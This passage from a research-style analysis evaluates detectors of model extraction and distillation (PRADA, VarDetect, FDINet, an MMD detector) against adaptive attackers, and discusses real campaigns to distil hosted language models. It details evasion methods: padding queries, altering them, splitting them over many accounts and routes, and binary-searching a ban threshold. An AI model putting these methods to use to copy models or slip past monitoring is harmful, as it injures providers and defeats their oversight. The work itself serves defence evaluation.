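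The published percentages make FDINet look stronger than it is. Yao and colleagues report overheads of 252% to 581% in their text, but these include the original 50,000 queries, whereas PRADA's percentages count only the added ones. An overhead of 300% therefore means three additional queries per attack query for PRADA and two for FDINet. In FDINet's weakest case, about 40% of the queries in the accepted stream were attack queries.

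Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect against attackers who alternate bursts of attack queries with ordinary ones. At an attack fraction of 10%, the attacker sends 10 attack queries and then 90 ordinary ones. VarDetect caught every attack at 15% except the one that sends unrelated photographs to the traffic-sign classifier, which it caught at 25%. On the clothing classifier, it missed the attacks at 5%.

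Pal and colleagues conclude that VarDetect multiplies the attacker's queries by between 4 and 6.67. Those multiples apply when attack queries make up 25% and 15% of the attacker's traffic, but VarDetect caught the attacks at those fractions, so evading it must take more queries. On the clothing classifier, 5.7 additional queries per attack query were too few to evade detection and 19 were enough, so the minimum lies between them. But VarDetect missed the attack that sent photographs to the traffic-sign classifier at 15%, so the minimum there lies between 3 and 5.7 additional queries per attack query.

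The VarDetect evaluation didn't include surrogates trained on the diluted streams, but its other results allow an estimate. If photographs made up 5% of an attacker's queries to the clothing classifier, the attacker would have 10,000 photographs answered after 200,000 queries. Without a defence, the same attack with 10,000 queries produced a surrogate with 71.81% accuracy, compared with 12.24% when VarDetect blocked the undiluted attack. An attacker who also sent 190,000 ordinary queries would therefore remove most of the protection.

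VarDetect may also have caught the diluted attacks at the stricter of the paper's two thresholds, which flags some honest users. Raising the threshold to avoid flagging them would let an attacker evade detection with less dilution.

### Changing the attack queries themselves

Padding doesn't change the attack queries, so the same number of them should produce an equally good surrogate. The surrogate might even be slightly better, because the attacker also receives answers to the padding. An attacker who alters the attack queries may not need additional ones, but the altered queries may be less useful for training the surrogate. Evaluating this second approach therefore requires training a surrogate, which most tests of it do not include.

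Pal and colleagues gave one attacker full access to VarDetect's encoder, which maps each image into the compressed space. The attacker followed the encoder's gradient to change each image in small steps, trying to move it towards the region for the victim's training images. They tested this attack against an MNIST digit classifier with step sizes from 0.0001 to 1 and up to 5,000 steps, and it never worked.

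This search didn't find images that VarDetect accepts on this dataset, but such images exist, because VarDetect accepts ordinary digits. Pal and colleagues mention no limit on how far an image could change. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 5,000 steps of 0.001 would be enough to turn any image into any other. Since the search had room to turn an attack image into a digit, the likelier explanation is that it got stuck.

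The attack may also have had the wrong goal. It pushed every image towards one point, the centre of the benign region, but VarDetect compares the distribution of an account's last 100 queries with that of the training images. A hundred images bunched around one point could raise the MMD even if each looked harmless alone. A stronger test would first confirm that the attack succeeds with no limit on changes to the images, then tighten the limit until it fails. If the attack fails even without a limit, its failure is not evidence that the detector is robust.

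Even a successful result would not have shown how good the surrogate was. An image that has become an ordinary digit gets past VarDetect, but the attacker learns from the victim's answer only how the victim classifies ordinary digits.

Yao and colleagues tested a comparable attack on FDINet, which they call feature correction. The attacker has a few of the victim's training images and a public pretrained network, and adjusts each query until its features in that network resemble those of a training image. The attacker can't use the victim's own network, which is a realistic restriction because an attacker who had that network wouldn't need to extract it. The table shows the share of attack blocks that FDINet flagged for two attacks that use natural images, Knockoff Nets and ActiveThief. The rates for unaltered queries are for blocks of 50 queries.

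| Victim's task | Attack | Unaltered | Altered with VGG11 | Altered with ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets | 80.3% | 51.3% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ActiveThief | 82.0% | 64.0% | 43.3% |
| Skin lesions | Knockoff Nets | 88.7% | 56.4% | 64.0% |
| Skin lesions | ActiveThief | 89.9% | 76.1% | 80.3% |
| Faces | Knockoff Nets | 83.9% | 86.8% | 87.0% |
| Faces | ActiveThief | 97.1% | 96.3% | 82.0% |
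| Traffic signs | Knockoff Nets | 100% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Traffic signs | ActiveThief | 95.6% | 99.9% | 100% |

The detection rate for these two attacks fell by less than one point on the traffic signs, but on CIFAR-10 the rate for Knockoff Nets fell by 48 points. Yao and colleagues describe the decrease for both attacks as slight, which is accurate for the traffic signs but not for Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10. For the four attacks that alter or generate images, the detection rate fell by about six points at most.

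The choice of public network also matters, and in both tests the network less similar to the victim hid the attack better. For the CIFAR-10 victim, a VGG19, ResNet50 hid the attack better than the closely related VGG11. For the skin-lesion victim, a ResNet50, VGG11 did better. The tests used only two public networks, so an attacker could probably reach a lower detection rate than the lowest in the table.

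The drop in detection rate has a less dramatic effect on delay. If blocks were independent, a detection rate of 80.3% would give an average delay of about 62 queries, and 32.1% would give about 156. Neither delay is long compared with most extraction attacks. But FDINet also flagged 2.8% of benign blocks in that test, so an honest customer who sent 500 queries would have a 25% chance of at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold to prevent this would probably reduce detection of the altered attack more than detection of the original.

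Yao and colleagues did not train any surrogates on the altered images, so the attacker may have lost a great deal of accuracy, or none, in exchange for the 48 points.

The June 2026 study by Liu and colleagues is the only one of these tests that trained surrogates. They used MeaeQ, an attack that selects its queries from Wikipedia text, against a victim model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One variant of the attack penalizes queries that would increase the MMD. The other, called projection, chooses queries closer to what the detector accepts.

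| Attack | Windows flagged, 5% attack fraction | Windows flagged, 10% and above | Surrogate accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MeaeQ | 84.0% | 100% | 76.38% | 78.33% |
| MMD penalty | 70.0% | 100% | 67.43% | 70.07% |
| Projection | 78.0% | 100% | 67.09% | 70.87% |

The MMD penalty is a poor trade for the attacker. It removed about a third of the surrogate's accuracy gain over guessing, which would score about 50% on a task with two answers. If windows are independent, it raises the expected delay at a 5% attack fraction from about 1,790 queries to 2,140, so roughly 18 more attack queries are answered before the alarm.

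The reduction in detection is uncertain. All three rates are consistent with 50 windows per attack, the number in the study's main setting. If that number applies here, the detector flagged 42, 35 and 39 windows. The difference between 42 and 39 could easily be chance, and even the drop to 35 is not conclusive. The loss of eight or nine points of accuracy is large by comparison, though Liu and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varies across repeated training runs.

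The table does not establish a fixed trade-off between stealth and quality. The projection variant was easier to detect and slightly less accurate than the penalty variant, so at least one of the two methods is not the best available. Liu and colleagues say that their adaptive test is representative, not exhaustive, and that stronger attackers could search larger pools of queries or rephrase them to match benign traffic. They ran the test on only one task, which was not the one where their detector is weakest. When SQuAD questions are the benign traffic, unaltered Wikipedia sentences already pass the detector at this fraction, so an attacker has little reason to adapt.

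The study doesn't report whether more queries would recover the accuracy the variants lost. If another few thousand Wikipedia sentences brought the surrogate back to 76%, the attacker could evade detection by sending those extra queries, without giving up nine points of accuracy. Measuring B′(q) requires training surrogates on altered streams of several sizes, and the study gives one result per variant.

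PRADA has also missed an attack that generates its own images and was not designed to evade it. The attack adjusts random noise until the current surrogate gives a chosen answer. Its developers ran PRADA on 300,000 images from an attack on an MNIST classifier, and PRADA flagged none of them. They think this is because the images grow out of normally distributed noise, which leaves the distances between them too small for PRADA to detect. The images came from the first five of the attack's 200 rounds, and the surrogate's quality at that stage was not reported. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the overhead figures for padding, because PRADA's distance test failed here without any padding.

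### Spreading the attack over many accounts

In all these tests, the attacker can change the queries but sends them in one stream. An attacker with several accounts can instead split unchanged queries across them. Juuti and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough accounts can circumvent PRADA, because it examines each client separately.

They don't say how many accounts that would take, but PRADA's minimum delay of 111 queries on the digits gives an upper bound. An attacker could split the entire 102,400-query attack across 931 accounts, sending at most 110 queries from each, and PRADA would never make a decision. This would require no additional queries and wouldn't reduce the surrogate's quality. The attacker would have to pay for the accounts, but none of the published tests of these detectors estimates what an account costs.

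Yao and colleagues tested FDINet's check for cooperating accounts on a simulated service with 100 clients, of whom 2 to 20 worked together on the same attack. FDINet first filters out clients whose queries look benign. It then compares the remaining clients in pairs and treats a pair as partners if a statistical test finds no significant difference between their feature distances. Yao and colleagues report an accuracy above 91% for every attack.

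However, each client sent 50,000 queries, which was enough for a full attack. With few queries, a statistical test rarely finds a significant difference between any two clients, so FDINet would tend to link unrelated accounts. It already had trouble distinguishing Knockoff Nets from ActiveThief, because both attacks took their images from the same collection. For the same reason, it might link two honest customers with similar photographs if they got through the first filter.

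The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret. The published formula appears to count only pairs of colluding clients, which would make the figure a detection rate with no matching false-alarm rate. If the formula instead counts all pairs of the 100 clients, a detector that never linked any clients would score about 96%, because that share of pairs are not partners when 20 clients collude.

### Campaigns against hosted language models

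Real campaigns spread their queries much more thinly than FDINet's simulated clients did. The more than 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 went through about 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account. A detector that monitored each account separately with a 1,500-query window would never have collected enough queries to classify the average account.

The average number of exchanges per account varied widely between labs. Moonshot made over 3.4 million exchanges through what Anthropic calls hundreds of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, Moonshot's accounts averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, enough for two full windows, while DeepSeek's and MiniMax's averaged about 570. The numbers also differ widely in two other campaigns. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*, gives figures for what Anthropic then called the largest known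 attack of this kind. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes a later campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. Khilar cites over 3,500 accounts for what is apparently the same campaign.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
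| Moonshot alone | over 3.4 million | hundreds | at least 3,400 |
| Alibaba, first report | over 28.8 million | nearly 25,000 | about 1,150 |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | over 151 million | over 3,500 | about 43,000 |

In the last campaign, the average account sent enough queries to fill the 1,500-query window 28 times. A long per-account window can therefore be useful against real distillers, but the attacker controls how many queries each account sends and so whether the window fills.

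A shorter window would let the detector judge more accounts, though not necessarily accurately. An account with 670 exchanges fills six windows of 100 queries. In the June 2026 study, MMD with 100-query windows caught 4.8% of windows at a 10% attack fraction. If the windows were independent, it would catch about a quarter of accounts that filled six windows at that fraction. Undiluted attack traffic would be much easier to catch.

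Some of the real traffic mixed attack queries with ordinary ones, though the proportions are not public. Anthropic describes one proxy network, a service that resells access to models, which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Padding like that in the laboratory tests costs such a network nothing, or even earns it money, because its customers pay for the ordinary queries. The multiples of 3 to 10 for PRADA and 1.5 to 4.8 for FDINet apply only if the attacker pays for every query. ClawBeat also mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, which let attackers charge the attack queries to someone else too.

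Some attackers used real requests as the attack. According to ClawBeat, they silently rerouted their own customers' requests to Claude, fed it conversations between users and their own models, and bought transcripts from resellers. Honest users wrote the rerouted requests, so a test of the queries' content can barely tell them apart from benign traffic. In the dilution derivation, this means the divergence between attack and benign traffic is close to zero even without dilution. Purchased transcripts are even harder to detect, because the buyer sends no queries and the people who did send them may never have intended to help train a model.

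Providers have evidence that the academic detectors don't use. Anthropic traced the February campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases through other companies that had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Such evidence may still expose an attacker who evades a test of query content, so the published adaptive tests may understate what a provider can detect.

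The laboratory tests may also understate how quickly attackers respond. In these tests, the attacker sticks to one way of evading the detector, and no banned account comes back under another name. Anthropic reports that when it bans one account in a proxy network, a new one takes its place. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax was reacting to a product, not a detector, but this suggests that the operators could change their prompts just as fast once Anthropic began banning their accounts.

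The September 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI describes campaigns that no single provider can see in full. It says the accused companies send requests through the model developers' own APIs, cloud providers and third-party aggregators, which automatically obscure who the user is. They also use a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations" and premium subscriptions that whole teams of developers share. The agencies believe the companies spread out their requests deliberately to avoid detection at any one point.

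This undermines how most evaluations define a stream. An aggregator's account can contain thousands of unrelated customers, while one attacker's queries can be spread across the logs of several companies. If an attacker split 6,000 queries evenly over four routes that don't share their logs, each route would carry 1,500, and a detector with a 1,500-query window would get its first full window only when the attacker had all 6,000 answers. The agencies therefore recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators correlate their activity. They also recommend watching for signs that don't depend on the content of the queries, such as new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, or subscriptions with far more traffic than expected for their price.

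The tests omit two other tactics described in the advisory. The campaigns switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, so they may lose little more than an account at the first alarm. They also check answer quality to detect countermeasures. This matters for defences such as D-ADD, which returns random labels to suspicious accounts, and for the agencies' own advice to alter responses subtly, because an attacker who notices worse answers can discard them and continue elsewhere. A fair test of such a defence would allow the attacker to do this.

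### Which quantities the tests measured

For the padding tests, the remaining detection rate is zero by construction, because the experimenters added queries until the detector stopped objecting.

| Test | Additional queries | Remaining detection | Surrogate from the altered stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, dummy queries | Calculated: 3 to 10 per attack query | Zero by construction | Not measured |
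| PRADA, images grown from noise | None needed | 0 of 300,000 images flagged | Not measured at that point |
| VarDetect, diluted attacks | Only a range: 5.7 to 19 per attack query on clothing images | Alarm or no alarm at each attack fraction | Not measured |
| VarDetect, access to the encoder | None needed | Every attempt detected | Not measured |
| FDINet, benign padding | 1.5 to 4.8 per attack query | Zero by construction | Not measured |
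| FDINet, feature correction | Not measured | 32% to 100% of blocks | Not measured |
| FDINet, cooperating accounts | Not measured | Over 91% accuracy in linking accounts | Not measured |
| MMD, two MeaeQ variants | Not measured | 70% and 78% of windows at a 5% attack fraction | About 67% accuracy, down from 76% |

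## Whether an evaluation without adaptive attackers supports a claim of protection

Many evaluations of extraction detectors replay attacks from earlier papers, count the alarms and conclude that the detector protects the model. The argument against that conclusion has four steps:

1. A claim that a detector protects a model is a claim about people who want a copy and will change their methods if the detector stops them.
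2. A test on published attacks covers only attackers who don't change their methods.
3. Real attackers can find out about the detector, or notice that the provider is blocking them.
4. The test therefore gives no evidence for the claim.

### Who the claim is about

Testing a detector on a fixed set of attacks is not enough alone to show that it protects a model, because a company that wants a copy and loses its account has good reason to try a different attack.

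"Protects" can also mean only that a detector works against existing attacks. Juuti and colleagues conclude that PRADA is "effective at protecting against most model extraction attacks developed to date", and testing it on those attacks is the right kind of evidence for that claim. But the claim doesn't cover later attacks, and a provider that installs a detector wants to know whether it will work against those.

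### What happened to defences against adversarial examples

Research on defending models against adversarial examples ran into the same problem earlier. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting such examples and bypassed all ten with inputs that fooled both the classifier and the detector. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on hiding the gradients, which attackers use to work out how to change an input, but left the model's weakness in place. New attacks that worked around the missing gradients broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

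In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for evaluating defences, from which Pal and colleagues conclude that a defence tested only on known attacks may fail against a simple adaptation that uses knowledge of the defence. Even adaptive testing isn't always enough. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive tests.

In 2023, Feng and colleagues attacked stateful defences against adversarial examples, the closest parallel to extraction detectors. Some attackers craft an adversarial example by sending the victim many slightly different versions of one image. A stateful defence stores past queries and rejects new ones that are too similar. Juuti and colleagues had called detecting such attacks a promising use for a detector like PRADA, because the attacks usually take thousands of queries per example. Feng and colleagues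 first sent probes to learn how similar two queries could be before the defence rejected one, then made their later queries different enough to avoid rejection. On several datasets, this raised the attacks' success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%.

Better tuning may not remove the weakness. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda et al.) derives upper limits on the detection rate of a general class of stateful defences and shows how detection trades off against false alarms.

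Defences against distillation have had similar failures. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a well-known defence seemed effective right after distillation but could fail once the attacker trained the surrogate further. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) likens the current state of distillation defences to the early stage of adversarial-example defences.

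The comparison is limited because an attacker who wants an adversarial example needs to succeed only once, while extraction takes many queries. Suppose a detector catches 30% of the windows in an evasive stream and the attacker needs 20 windows of answers. If all 20 come from one account, the chance of never setting off an alarm is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. A detector that catches only a minority of windows can therefore still be useful against a single account. It loses this advantage if the attacker uses a new account for each window, because the attacker then gets all the answers from each account before the detector reaches its first verdict on it.

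### How attackers learn about a detector

Attackers can read the papers that describe published detectors, and the original code for PRADA, VarDetect and the MMD detector is public. A provider that uses one of these detectors can still hide its settings and reference traffic, but not the method.

An attacker can also use bans to find a detector's threshold. Suppose the provider bans every account whose attack fraction is above an unknown threshold. The attacker runs one account at 50%, then tries 25% if the provider bans it or 75% if not, and keeps halving the remaining range. Seven accounts are enough to find the threshold to within one percentage point. A real detector's results vary from window to window, so the search would take more accounts, but still few for an operation that already runs thousands.

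A provider can make it harder for an attacker to tell that it has been detected by responding to an alarm without a visible ban. If the provider returns random labels, as D-ADD does, the attacker can still find out by occasionally sending an image whose label is obvious and checking the answer. Subtler changes to the answers are harder to notice.

Some attackers, such as those who take their prompts from an ordinary pool, get past a detector without learning anything about it.

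### How much a passed test is worth

The fourth step of the argument is slightly too strong, because a test on published attacks can show that a detector does not protect a model. A detector that misses known attacks won't stop people who use them, and PRADA and SEAT failed this way on text. Passing is weak evidence of protection, since a detector that would fail against adaptive attackers will usually pass too.

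Some invented numbers show how weak. Suppose one proposed detector in ten would hold up against adaptive attackers, and that all of these pass the test on published attacks. Suppose 90% of the other detectors also pass, because their designers developed them with the same attacks in mind. The chance that a detector which passes would hold up is then:

$$\frac{0.1\times 1}{0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.9}\approx 11\%$$

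The test raised the chance that the detector is robust from 10% to 11%. A test is informative only if fragile detectors often fail it. If only 30% of fragile detectors passed an adaptive test, passing it would raise the chance to 27%. If a second team then ran another adaptive test, equally hard and independent of the first, passing both would raise it to 55%.

The argument therefore holds in a weaker form: an evaluation without adaptive attackers can rule out a claim of protection, but hardly supports one.

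### Objections

Many attackers probably never adapt. They download a published tool, run it and give up when the provider closes their account. A test on published tools measures how well a detector stops them, which has some value depending on how many answers they would collect. Suppose 90 hobbyists each try to collect 10,000 answers with published tools, while one organised campaign collects 151 million, as a campaign reported by Anthropic did. A detector that stopped every hobbyist before the first answer but missed the campaign would keep only 0.6% of the answers from being collected. The tools also change, and once a skilled programmer adds a way around the detector to a public tool, everyone who downloads the new version can use it.

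Another objection is that a provider can keep its detector secret. Kerckhoffs's principle comes from cryptography, where the secret is a key that users can replace quickly if it leaks. A detector also has replaceable parts, such as its threshold, sentence encoder and reference traffic. If a provider can change these in an afternoon while attackers need a month to work out the new settings, secrecy could keep the provider ahead for a long time.

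A provider can test how long secrecy delays an attacker. A team with ordinary paid accounts and no inside information could try to extract the model without being detected, and record how many accounts, queries and days it needed. The evaluations of PRADA, VarDetect and the MMD detector don't include such a test. Secrecy doesn't help against attackers who would evade the detector without knowing how it works, such as those who send ordinary prompts or use a separate account for every hundred queries.

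A defence can also be worth having if it only makes attacks more expensive. Safes are a familiar example: their ratings give the number of minutes they withstand a skilled person with tools. But those ratings come from testers who try to break the safe in the fastest way they can find. For a detector, the equivalent is the cost of the cheapest evasion. Let C₀ be the cost of reaching a given surrogate quality without a detector, and Cₐ the cost of reaching the same quality with evasion method a. The detector multiplies the attacker's costs by:

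$$F=\min_a \frac{C_a}{C_0}$$

Each evasion an experimenter tries can only give an upper bound on F, so the lower bound that Juuti and colleagues calculated for padding is not a lower bound on F. Padding would multiply the number of queries by four to eleven, but splitting the attack over many accounts takes no extra queries, so F is 1 if accounts are free.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) applies the same reasoning to defences that change a model's answers. It judges each defence against the attacker's best response, and warns of a cat-and-mouse cycle if researchers test each new defence only against the weak attacker its designers assumed. A claim that a defence raises attackers' costs therefore needs adaptive tests as much as a claim of protection does.

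The factor also has to be large enough to deter the attacker. If an extraction costs $1,000 and the surrogate is worth $1 million to the attacker, multiplying the cost by eleven will not be enough.

Figures from live services, such as Anthropic's, have an advantage over every laboratory test because real attackers already react to the defences. Providers could therefore argue that they don't need simulated attackers. But a provider can count only the extraction it recognises, so its figures can make a detector look effective even when attackers are evading it.

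Suppose attackers take 100 million answers a month, of which the provider recognises 90 million. The provider then installs a new detector. Some attackers give up and others learn to evade it, so the provider now recognises 5 million answers and misses 60 million. The provider would report a 94% fall in the answers taken, although the true fall, from 100 million to 65 million, is 35%.

A provider can roughly estimate how much real extraction it misses by running extraction campaigns against itself without telling the staff who operate the detector. If the staff found 15 of 20 such campaigns, the estimated miss rate would be 25%. This estimate assumes that the planted campaigns resemble real ones, and some of them would have to react to bans.

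The last objection is that a failed adaptive attack doesn't prove much either. The people who run it often designed the detector and want it to pass, and the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke show how often such tests miss something. This is a good reason to distrust a single adaptive test, but not to omit adaptive tests. A failed attack is more informative the more likely it was to break a fragile detector, and the attack on VarDetect's encoder was probably too weak to do that. A failure is also more informative if the attackers were outsiders who would have been rewarded for succeeding.

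An attack can also evade a defence and still be useless to the attacker. Liu and colleagues check for this in their language-model benchmark, which includes defences that hide a signal in the victim's answers. Their two adaptive attacks reword the answers, or translate them into French and back, before training a surrogate on them. Rewording could destroy both the signal and the surrogate's performance, so Liu and colleagues test for both. The attacks leave the queries unchanged, so the benchmark has no adaptive test for its three query detectors. Kurmanji and colleagues argued in the title of a June 2026 position paper that benchmarks for unauthorised distillation should evaluate attack and defence together, under the constraints of an API.

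### A theoretical limit: covert learning

Further tests can't rule out an attack that nobody has thought of, so some researchers have looked for proofs. In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) consider a biologist who wants to learn which molecules bind to a protein but has to run the experiments in a laboratory where everyone can see them. They ask whether the biologist can choose experiments that teach nobody else anything useful. An attacker whose queries a provider monitors is in a similar position, and Canetti and Karchmer point out that their method for choosing experiments would get past such monitoring.

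The method relies on the problem of learning parity with noise (LPN). A parity function looks at certain positions in a string of zeros and ones and returns 1 if an odd number of them contain a one. When every answer is correct, anyone can find those positions by solving linear equations, given enough random strings and their answers. Nobody knows an efficient way to find them when a small share of the answers are wrong, and Canetti and Karchmer assume that none exists.

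Suppose the victim f is a parity function and the attacker wants its answer to a revealing query q. The attacker first asks for the answers to n random strings a₁ to aₙ. The attacker then picks secret bits s₁ to sₙ and a string e that consists mostly of zeros, and sends a masked query instead of q:

$$q' = q + s_1a_1 + \dots + s_na_n + e$$

All additions are modulo 2, position by position. To anyone who doesn't know the secret bits, the masked query looks like another random string, and telling the two apart would amount to solving LPN. But the answer is useful to the attacker, because a parity function preserves addition:

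$$f(q') = f(q) + s_1f(a_1) + \dots + s_nf(a_n) + f(e)$$

The attacker already has the answers to the random strings and knows the secret bits, so it can subtract those terms, leaving f(q) + f(e). The f(e) term and errors in the victim's answers sometimes make the result wrong, but the attacker can still recover the function if the noise is low enough.

Canetti and Karchmer extend the method to decision trees, which classify an input through a series of tests. A decision tree doesn't preserve addition, so the attacker can't decode each answer separately. Instead, the attacker combines all the answers to find which simple parity functions the tree resembles, and builds an approximation from those. This works for trees whose size is at most polynomial in the input length.

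Karchmer later used this approach to prove a limit on observational defences, his term for detectors that analyse the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers before they can copy the model. If the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem is hard enough, no polynomial-time observational defence with a basic form of completeness can also be sound for models that polynomial-size decision trees can compute.

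The attack in the proof works against every detector of this kind without adapting, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one is in use. For these models, even a perfect record against every known attack would not show that an observational defence is sound.

The theorem does not settle the case of large neural networks. The masked queries look like random strings of bits, so they resemble honest traffic only if honest customers also send random strings. As image pixels, they would be noise, which VarDetect flags easily. Karchmer extends the method to some less uniform inputs, in which each position has its own probability of being one, but the positions must still be independent. Neighbouring pixels in photographs and words in sentences depend heavily on each other. The extension also covers only functions that depend on very few of their inputs, such as about ten out of a thousand.

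A polynomial attack is efficient in theory but may still take more queries than any customer could afford. A provider can also use evidence outside the theorem, such as payment records.

On the other hand, large neural networks may be easier to copy covertly than decision trees. Canetti and Karchmer note that covert learning matters only when random examples aren't enough to learn from. An attacker who can learn from ordinary inputs doesn't need special queries that would have to be disguised. Ordinary CIFAR-10 images, for example, were enough to copy the classifier in Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments.

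In Karchmer's framework, a proof of protection would show that the detector accepts only streams that look benign and that learning the model from benign-looking queries is computationally hard. A better detector can help only with the first condition. An attacker who has suitable images can learn that CIFAR-10 classifier from benign queries, so even a perfect test of query content would not prevent extraction. The test could still stop attackers who have no such images and must send unusual ones.

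No general answer is available for large networks. Zhao and colleagues concluded in their 2025 survey that current theory cannot quantify the fundamental limits of model extractability.

### Which evidence supports which claim

The exact wording of a claim matters outside research too. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* points out that companies may use a defence to protect intellectual property or to argue that they comply with regulations. The table lists claims from weakest to strongest. Each row up to the fifth also needs the evidence in the rows above it.

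| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The detector flags this attack at this false-alarm rate | Attack streams and new benign streams of the same length, with error margins |
| It flags the attack before the surrogate is useful | Detection delay and a budget curve for the same victim, starting at zero queries |
| It also flags attacks it was not designed for | Attacks and benign users that other people chose after the designers had fixed the threshold |
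| It raises the attacker's costs by this factor | The cheapest evasion that skilled testers could find, including the use of many accounts, with a surrogate trained on the resulting answers and prices for queries and accounts |
| It protects the model against attackers with these resources | Repeated attempts by independent teams who can react to bans, and planted campaigns in live traffic |
| It prevents extraction | A proof that no stream the detector accepts is enough to train a useful surrogate |

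Juuti and colleagues' main claim, that PRADA can "detect all prior model extraction attacks with no false positives", belongs in the first row. Their tests on the two earlier attacks support it, within the limits of a small set of simulated clients. Their padding calculation is relevant to the fourth row but covers only one way of evading the detector. The name PRADA, which stands for "Protecting against DNN Model Stealing Attacks", sounds like a fifth-row claim, but the evidence doesn't support that claim. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who imitates benign traffic can circumvent PRADA. They leave robustness against such attackers to future work and doubt that PRADA can be reliably deployed in every setting.

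Pal and colleagues make several claims for VarDetect, and some go well beyond their evidence. They claim that it detects all three classes of attack in the literature, which fits the first row, and their results support this for suitable thresholds. They also write that blocking foils the attacks, which belongs in the second row. That holds for attackers who send unrelated photographs, but not for those who send altered images of clothing. In the abstract, they add that VarDetect detects even adaptive attackers who know about it, although it missed the attacks diluted to 5% in their own test. They are more careful about dilution in the conclusion, where they claim only that VarDetect increases the number of innocuous queries an attacker has to send. That claim belongs in the fourth row, where the evidence would have to include surrogates and other evasions. But they also write in the conclusion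 that VarDetect halted extraction altogether in the other adaptive attack. This comes close to the last row, and the evidence for it is that one search method failed on one dataset of digits.

Liu and colleagues describe their MMD detector as a strong empirical baseline for detecting extraction. This claim belongs in the first row, and their tests on fourteen pairs of attack and benign traffic support it, at least for traffic like the public datasets they used. They also say that monitoring can catch extraction before the attacker completes a surrogate. That claim belongs in the second row, but they didn't measure how good the surrogates were at the time of the alarm.

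Liu and colleagues also claim that the detector works in practical deployments when attackers add cover queries, slow down or spread their queries over several accounts. Their mixed windows are a reasonable model of cover queries. The windows represent a campaign spread over many accounts only if the provider has already grouped those accounts' queries into one window, and identifying the right accounts may be the hardest part. The claim about practical deployments would need evidence from the fourth row or below. In their limitations, Liu and colleagues claim less, calling the detector a monitoring baseline "rather than a complete defense against fully adaptive white-box extraction".
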